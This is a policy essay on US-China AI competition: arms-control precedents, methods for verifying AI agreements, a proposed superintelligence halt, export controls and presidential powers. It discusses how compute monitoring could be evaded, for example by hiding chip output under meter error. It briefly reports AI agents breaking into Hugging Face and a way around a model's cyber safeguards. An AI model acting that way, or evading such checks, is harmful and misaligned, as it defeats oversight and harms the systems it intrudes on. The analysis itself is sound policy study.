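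The largest difference is that China does not need American protection. It has its own nuclear weapons and hosts no American troops that Washington could threaten to withdraw. It wants American chips and export markets, but it can retaliate by withholding rare earths. By Miller's reasoning, a threat would work best on Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, but the United States wants them to use American AI. They matter mainly as suppliers to China. The closest nuclear precedent for pressing suppliers is the long dispute with France and West Germany over their nuclear exports, in which American pressure worked more slowly than it had on Park.

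The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a poor model for controls aimed at China. The Soviet Union already had the bomb when it agreed to keep others from getting one, and nobody was asking it to give up its own programme. China might similarly agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists or smaller states, but it has no comparable reason to help the United States hold back Chinese companies.

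## Agreements between rival powers and how they were verified

China would have more reason to accept limits on AI if American companies accepted them too. A strong state can sometimes use such a bargain to get terms it could not impose, but it has to give something up, and each side needs a way to check that the other is complying. The United States failed to reach such a bargain on nuclear weapons in 1946, when it was the only country that had them.

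### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. They did not trust inspection alone, because a government that ran its own reactors could always divert some of the material. Under their plan, only the authority could lawfully run such plants, so any other plant would be a clear sign of cheating.

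Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted governments to ban the weapons first, destroy existing ones within three months, and settle enforcement afterwards. A UN commission endorsed the American version in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

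Some historians blame the Baruch Plan's failure on its terms. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme early on, while the United States kept its bombs. Even after the United States gave them up, its scientists would have known how to build more. Others doubt that better terms would have helped. David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Washington offered. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and his spies had already obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb.

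Inspection was a further obstacle because surveyors looking for uranium would have learned where Soviet factories and bases were, at a time when American bomber crews had only poor maps of the country. Of the three explanations, the one about Stalin's intentions has the strongest evidence, but they are compatible, since a leader who feared American bombers had reason both to build a bomb and to keep surveyors out.

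The monopoly also gave Washington limited leverage. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and was sending most of its army home, so it could not easily threaten war to get its way. American officials also thought they had time. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

### Enough monitoring to reassure, too much to be safe

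Two rivals that both build weapons often end up poorer and no safer from each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to stop because monitoring good enough to show that each side is complying can also show an enemy where to strike. If any monitoring that could verify compliance would also reveal too much, the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

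The figures below are illustrative. They describe a country that has promised to limit its missiles.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a violation | Share of permitted missiles an attacker could then find |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 20% |
| Visits to declared factories | 60% | 40% |
| Visits anywhere at short notice | 90% | 80% |

If the rival insists on an 80 percent chance of catching a violation, and the host can't risk exposing more than half of its missiles, they can't reach a deal. The host could make a deal possible by putting enough missiles on submarines that it no longer matters if an attacker finds the rest. Alternatively, the two sides could limit something that satellites can easily see, such as missile silos, so that they need no visits.

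Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq fits the argument especially well. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN weapons inspectors throughout the 1990s, partly because it thought they were helping the United States to find and kill him. American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on his security services, and American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' sites in December 1998. Iraq had by then destroyed most of its banned weapons, but it could not prove this without exposing the regime.

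The theory assumes that both sides would gain from a deal they could verify. That may not have been true of Stalin in 1946, and it may not be true of a government that expects to win an arms race.

### What made some treaties verifiable

| Agreement | Main limit | How the parties checked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with less for France and Italy | Naval attachés and public budgets | Navies built large cruisers instead; Japan gave notice in 1934 |
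| SALT I, 1972 | Numbers of missile silos and missile submarines; missile defences | Satellites and other remote collection | Both sides put more warheads on each missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Inspectors at bases and factories until 2001 | Washington accused Russia of cheating in 2014 and left in 2019 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No nuclear weapons for any but five states | International inspectors at civilian nuclear sites | North Korea left; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined |
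| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections of military and industrial sites | Syria kept and used some of its weapons |

The naval powers at the Washington Conference of 1921–22 needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build in a large, visible shipyard. The United States also had many ships to bargain with, and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many of them unfinished. Britain was deep in debt and could not have afforded to match these ships if they had been finished. Japan wanted a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one, but Hughes held out because American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's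 instructions and knew it would settle for 60 percent. The treaty gave the United States equality with the British navy without the expense of finishing the ships, which Congress was reluctant to fund.

Verification was harder for the superpowers because the Soviet Union kept foreigners away from its bases. In 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year to check whether tremors on Soviet soil were nuclear tests, and Moscow offered three. They settled for banning tests everywhere except underground, where tests were hardest to detect from abroad. By 1972 both sides could count silos and submarines by satellite, so the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements limited those. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. Allowing this monitoring revealed little that the other side didn't already know, and both sides had submarines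 that could survive a surprise attack.

SALT also showed that detecting a violation does not end it quickly. American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Soviet leaders denied for six years that the radar broke the treaty limiting missile defences, then admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk. A complete ban made checking easier, because any missile of the banned type was a violation. President Reagan had proposed the ban in 1981, but Soviet leaders had little reason to accept it until the United States began putting its own missiles in Western Europe in 1983. That took money for the missiles and allied governments willing to host them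 despite huge protests. The treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and was much more open to inspection than his predecessors.

The Reagan administration withdrew its demand for inspections almost anywhere when Gorbachev accepted it, because American intelligence agencies and arms companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. The United States, though the more open society, also faced a trade-off between transparency and security.

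Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors mainly visit countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers keep their military sites closed. Most of the inspected countries therefore have few nuclear secrets to protect, but those that fear attack are an exception. After the June 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran restricted inspectors' access, and Iranian officials accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of paving the way for the bombing.

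How well inspectors can verify a weapons ban depends on the technology, as chemical and biological weapons show. A chemical arsenal needs tonnes of particular ingredients, which inspectors can trace through declared factories. They have confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. A biological weapon can start from a vial, so inspectors have far less to trace. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, arguing that it would expose biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements are hardest when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors then have to examine many sites closely, which exposes many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

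By that standard, AI software looks more like biology. Advanced chips are closer to chemical precursors, because few factories make them and a large project needs thousands.

### Six ways to check what AI chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to check compliance with AI agreements without exposing secrets. The paper considers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A developer would declare what it ran on its chips, and inspectors would confirm that the declaration was true and that the resulting model met the rules. Inspectors would also have to confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work and that no one had a hidden data centre.

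| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip keeps a secure record of the code it runs | Each side must trust hardware that the other may have altered |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have vetted reads the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and a trusted computer repeats parts of the declared work | Nobody has yet shown that a cheat could not fool the tests |
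| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Loyal or frightened staff may say nothing |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily check the evidence |

Inspectors would audit a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. If the developer had faked 5 percent of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one fake. The trusted computer could report only whether the results matched, so foreign inspectors would never need to see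 the model. This is the scheme's most valuable feature, because inspectors could run more checks, and so be more likely to catch cheating, without learning more about the model.

An accurate record of one training run doesn't show whether the same machines also did a second, undeclared run, so inspectors would also compare a data centre's power use with its declared work. If they could measure the work of 100,000 chips only to within 5 percent, the owner could hide the output of 5,000.

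After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues conclude that each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed. They also call the layers largely independent, which seems too generous for the three that rely on people, because a security service that intimidates possible whistleblowers will probably also coach staff for their interviews. These personnel layers need little preparation. The three technical layers share fewer weaknesses, but they do not yet work. A determined state could probably get around the chips, taps and sensors until engineers solve many problems, including how to check a finished chip against its published design and how to build enclosures that reveal tampering.

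This research would cost little by federal standards, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, government AI safety institutes and philanthropists could pay for it. Allies matter more for new chip features, because TSMC would have to build them into Nvidia's chips. China would also have to trust those features in American-designed hardware. Taps and sensors might be easier to agree on, since engineers from both countries could build and inspect them together and attach some versions to existing chips.

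### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far more demanding use of verification. Their group at MIRI believes that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

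The agreement would limit the number of operations used in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Even some past models exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site.

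At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in less than three hours. An imprecise meter might miss the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach that limit in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues would therefore put inspectors inside the data centres at first, and replace some of them with chip features as reliable ones became available.

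First, the coalition would have to find the world's existing chips and move them into monitored facilities. It would search for them using intelligence, compulsory reporting and surprise inspections, and track new chips from the factory. China and the United States would each run their own checks instead of relying on an international body, and the agreement would protect those checks, much as SALT protected satellites. The two countries would initially make up the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and could add other powerful states later.

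The coalition would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, then impose sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, it would disrupt the offending project. Scher and colleagues think that the two powers could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else. That seems plausible for countries that import all their chips. Enforcement against the United States or China would be much harder, because the other power could do little beyond leaving the agreement or risking a war.

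| Requirement | Six verification layers | Draft halt |
|---|---|---|
| US budget | Research, tests and trusted computers | All of that, plus inspectors at every large site and economic losses from the halt |
| Allies | Taiwanese production of any new chip features | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands tracking chips and tools, and other states accepting inspection |
| Intelligence | One layer among six | Finding nearly all existing chips and watching researchers |
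| Not yet available | Proven chip features, taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures | The same technology, a full count of chips, a working council and political support |

A complete list of chip sites would also give saboteurs a list of targets, and gathering the chips together would make them easier to destroy. The added risk is modest for the largest data centres, which satellites can already find, but smaller ones would lose the protection of being unknown. The United States would give up more privacy than China because it has most of the chips. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it would also give up its technological lead.

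Restricting research would be the weakest part of the plan. If training methods improved at the rate Scher and Thiergart cited, a training run at the legal limit could match R1 about 15 months after the draft appeared. The coalition would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban, but small research teams are hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but accept that new methods could weaken it.

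### Would an agreement bind only the compliant?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any AI arms control agreement with China. They expect China to sign and then cheat, as they say Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did under Cold War nuclear agreements. They argue that American courts and companies would enforce the rules at home, while the Communist Party would exempt Chinese companies. In their view, China would also gain from anything that slowed the United States, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips.

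They add that AI cannot be counted and capped like missiles. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the best defence against a sophisticated AI is a better one. (A language model, Claude, largely wrote the section of their article that makes this case, as they disclose.)

The Soviet record supports them only in part. The Soviet Union cheated massively on biological weapons, which nobody could inspect, but destroyed its intermediate-range missiles in front of American inspectors. The radar at Krasnoyarsk shows that even visible cheating can go on for years. But Washington knew about the radar and could prepare a response, so the agreement did not constrain only the side that complied.

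Dodge and Hochberg's point about inspection is right for uses of AI but weaker for training. Baker and colleagues propose checking which code ran on thousands of chips, which inspectors can count, rather than counting a model's abilities. Such checks might catch a large forbidden training run, but they would do little about a criminal using an existing model. Dodge and Hochberg still have good reason to say that nobody can verify such an agreement until someone builds and tests the necessary devices.

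The argument about relative advantage is harder to answer, because a halt would help the country that is behind. Scher and colleagues accept this disadvantage because they think winning the race would be disastrous for the winner too. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so they want both countries to stop. A government that expects to control superintelligence and profit from it would reach the opposite conclusion. The dispute is therefore as much about how dangerous the technology is as about whether China would cheat.

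### The US-China AI dialogue

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. They held a first session during trade talks in late September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's state visit that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept its own, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

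The US-China channel for AI incidents had no starting date when the White House announced it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the governments had not said which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold and hire technical staff.

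The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1971 to tell each other about accidents involving nuclear weapons. Neither side had to disarm or admit inspectors, and both wanted to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The AI channel could work for the same reasons, even between governments that trust each other little.

Bessent described a wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides also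 agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account does not mention inspections, military AI or limits on training.

The next day, Bessent claimed a more specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the pledge appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments wrote in their accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more military activity but is easier to deny.

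TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the new pledge or what counts as a major operation. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because a commander can approve a machine's recommendation without reading it, and an inspector who studied the command system closely enough to notice would also learn how to attack it. The pledge may still hold if each side fears losing control of its own weapons, but then it adds little to what both would do anyway.

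The two governments had planned another AI session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve together. He thinks China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept limits now. Trump's position also leaves little to negotiate. He said after Shenzhen that the two countries could establish safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

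## Retaliation, domestic politics and law: why available power goes unused

In the autumn of 2025, China threatened the supply of rare earths and got the United States to suspend an export control it had issued only six weeks earlier. These metals go into the magnets in car motors, fighter jets and guided missiles, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's supply, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Washington also holds back because departments disagree, companies want to sell, and the president has few explicit powers over AI developers.

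### Rare earths and the trade truce

In December 2024, just after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. China did much more damage in April 2025, when it responded to Trump's tariffs on most of the world by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

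Chinese officials approved the licences slowly. By May, China's magnet exports had fallen to about a quarter of their level a year earlier, and Ford had stopped work at a Chicago car factory for about a week. The magnets are a tiny part of a car's cost, but a factory cannot finish the car without them. Arms makers needed the same metals.

Washington first retaliated by stopping sales of chip design software to China. It lifted that ban in early July, after China agreed to approve more rare-earth licences. Later that month, the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, a decision Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the same deal.

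The dispute escalated again on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which applies Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains that BIS adds the owners' stakes together and applies the strictest terms that any of them faces. A company owned 30 percent by one listed group and 25 percent by another would therefore need a licence. Without the rule, a listed company can keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name until BIS finds and lists the subsidiary too.

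Ten days later China added more rare earths, industrial diamonds and battery technology to its controls. It also claimed the right to license some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He and Xi then agreed in South Korea on 30 October that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and China would suspend its October controls, each for a year.

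The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. BIS has extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to that date, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), and on 9 November China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to match, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. China has also suspended its December 2024 ban on critical mineral exports until 27 January. However, it still requires licences and forbids exports to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on China, which could upset the negotiations.

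Neither side gave up its main controls, but China showed that it could answer further American measures with damaging retaliation. It is less clear how often it would do so. On 24 November, five days after BIS's new rule on foreign data centres took effect, China announced the extension to 27 January. American officials may therefore have feared retaliation more than they needed to, although China could be saving its response for the January deadline.

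### What China learned from American controls

Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that a state weakens its chokepoints by using them too often. Each use shows foreign governments and companies that their dependence is dangerous, so they start paying for alternatives that would otherwise be too expensive. As they switch, the state loses some of its leverage. Other states may also copy the method.

China's October 2025 controls fit the second part of the argument well, since they closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China seems to have learned from Washington how to write rules that reach goods made in other countries. But it knew before the American chip controls that minerals could be a weapon. It reportedly held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat.

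The same reasoning applies to China's own chokepoint, rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company does not plan to open its larger magnet factory until 2028. Until factories like this are running, China can use its leverage again with little immediate harm to itself.

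### Megaspeed, from warning to listing

Fear of upsetting the truce may also explain why BIS took so long to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons put the total since June 2024 at $4.8 billion.

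A joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the statement announced no charges.

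The investigation was so little known that in October 2025, about a year after it began, Senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick to open one (Senator Cotton's office (2025)). BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

By then the case had become a scandal. On 29 October the New York Times had reported that American officials saw Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the target of a Chinese intelligence operation involving Alice Huang (no relation). He later acknowledged an affair. China calls the spying accusation groundless. American officials disagree about whether Chinese intelligence had recruited her, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said investigators have reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

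Much of what the public knows about the government's delay comes from unnamed officials.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Commerce investigated from 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025 | Official statement |
| Treasury, Defense, State and the trade representative's office favoured listing Megaspeed for months, and Commerce did not | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in public |
| Lutnick received a classified warning in May 2026 | Unnamed sources; Commerce did not comment |
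| Lutnick resisted a listing because it could raise trade tensions with China | Unnamed sources |
| Bessent confronted Lutnick about it in the White House on 5 November | Unnamed sources; Commerce denies it |
| Commerce suspended its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators | Press reports that members of Congress cite |

Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the May memo was mainly about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, though it also drew on the smuggling investigation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had it drafted before Trump's trip to China. Trump has said that officials may have shown it to him but that it made little impression. On 14 May, during the trip, Reuters reported that Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips. Nvidia had received some H200 licences months earlier, so the memo could not have affected every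 approval.

Bessent's public comments are better evidence, because he put his name to them. When reporters asked why Megaspeed was not on the list, he said "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Formally, a committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result. If Bessent is right about who supported a listing, Commerce apparently blocked it by controlling what came to a vote.

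The delay has several possible explanations. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash* repeats the claim that Lutnick feared a quarrel with China. In her letter to Lutnick, Senator Maria Cantwell stresses Nvidia's influence and asks about a reported $1.2 billion stake in Nvidia held by Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick once ran and his sons now run (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)). But the Justice Department had itself asked for the case, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*. Prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to hold back so that a suspect does not learn of an investigation. That reason became much weaker in October 2025, when the New York Times reported on this investigation.

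Fear of a quarrel with China fits the wider pattern best. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between the start of the truce in October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Reuters had reported in June that the government was also holding off on DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Nvidia's influence could help explain the delay over Megaspeed, but it is a poor explanation for a pause that covered every company.

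The listing may have come too late to matter much, because Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. It therefore mainly affects spare parts, other suppliers and the related companies, one of which Alibaba owns. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that BIS left out a footnote it needed to cover Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says another rule already covers the advanced ones wherever they are made, which seems right for Nvidia's best chips.

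The November rule on foreign data centres shows the same split inside the government. BIS announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue it. The rule came out 17 days after the first Times story. Officials may have drafted it earlier, but they were evidently able to override Commerce's reluctance once waiting became more politically damaging.

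### Nvidia's access and the price of a licence

Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that cutting off China would "immediately concede 40-50-60% of the world" to Chinese suppliers (Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026)). An immediate loss is hard to believe while Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia, but the claim is more plausible over a decade if Chinese factories catch up. At the same hearing, Huang admitted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China and argued that no company could stop them on its own.

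Nvidia has unusual access to the White House. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him 11 days later. In between, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The scandal had wiped about $1.5 trillion from the company's value (CBS News, *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*). A fall that large reduces many Americans' savings, which gives any president a reason to care about Nvidia's sales.

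The H20 and H200 decisions show how such access can affect policy. In July 2025, after Huang met Trump, the administration said it would license H20 sales. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip's sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. When he approved sales of the much stronger H200 that December, he set the government's share at 25 percent.

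These payments raise two legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court has enforced the ban strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the services the ship used. A share of chip revenue looks even more like a tax. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

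The administration found a partial way around this in January 2026. H200 chips bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, and Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips as they entered the country, using a law that allows import tariffs for national security. A court might still treat the tariff as an export tax, because it exempts chips that stay in American data centres. But Nvidia, the company best placed to sue, has a reason not to, because it wants the export licences.

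Cantwell calls the fee "a perverse financial incentive" to approve sales, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China's access*. On $10 billion of chips, the tariff would raise $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's annual budget. The money goes to the Treasury, but the Treasury secretary pushed for tighter controls, so officials have not always followed the incentive. The fee also strengthens the European complaint of a double standard over ASML, because Nvidia can pay to keep its Chinese sales.

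Politics can also push the government to use its power. Republicans and Democrats both attacked Huang at the hearing, and the Republican chair, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December.

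### What a president can order AI developers to do

The Defense Production Act gives the president more power to obtain AI than to stop it. He can make companies put defence orders first and direct how they allocate scarce materials and services. But he can control how they distribute a good in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, as advanced chips might well be.

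It is less clear whether the president could use the Defense Production Act to make a developer change its model. Commerce Department rules let a company refuse an order for something it does not normally supply, and a developer could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product. The question nearly came up in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic because it would not drop its limits on military use of its models. Hegseth instead declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

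The act also lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Biden used this power to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Another president could quickly restore the requirement. Ordering a developer to stop training would be much harder to justify, because Congress wrote the act to get things made.

Emergency powers have similar limits. Once a president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block dealings in which a foreign party has an interest. He could use it to stop an American developer from serving a Chinese company, but it gives him little power over a model that Americans train for American customers. A 1934 law lets him take over or close communications facilities in wartime, though no court has decided whether that covers a data centre.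 He also cannot simply claim an inherent power. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

In February 2026 the court also ruled, by six votes to three, that the emergency powers act does not authorise tariffs. The president can still freeze assets and block transactions under the act, but he can no longer use it to threaten tariffs of any size, on any country, within days, as he did when China tightened its rare-earth controls in October 2025. Other trade laws allow tariffs, but they require an investigation first or cap the rate and duration. The ruling did not affect export controls, but it removed one of the fastest ways to respond to Chinese retaliation.

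Export law has proved to be the government's strongest power over AI models. On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their cyber safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, since American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone, including Americans. The government later reversed its ban on Fable 5.

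Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. The Chinese developer Z.ai released a model the next day and advertised that anyone could download it. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so BIS can have affected only the release's timing and marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Chinese models receive most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But most of their growth there came before June, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users. A loss of trust is plausible and would extend Farrell and Newman's warning to software, but there is little evidence yet of how much business it has cost.

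No federal law lets the president license AI developers or impose auditors on them, which is one reason the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump also did not want binding rules. In his June executive order, he set up a voluntary review of new models' cyber abilities and disclaimed any licensing system. Regulators might still treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but a company could avoid that by withdrawing the promise first. Congress could make the commitments compulsory but has not.

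### Would a crisis free this power?

An optimistic reading is that the United States has ample capacity and would use it in an emergency. In June, officials took two frontier models off the market within hours. They issued the data-centre rule and listed Megaspeed within four weeks of the first Times story, after doing neither for more than a year. Congress approved trillions of dollars in spending during the pandemic. On this view, leaders delayed by choice and would quickly change course if they were frightened.

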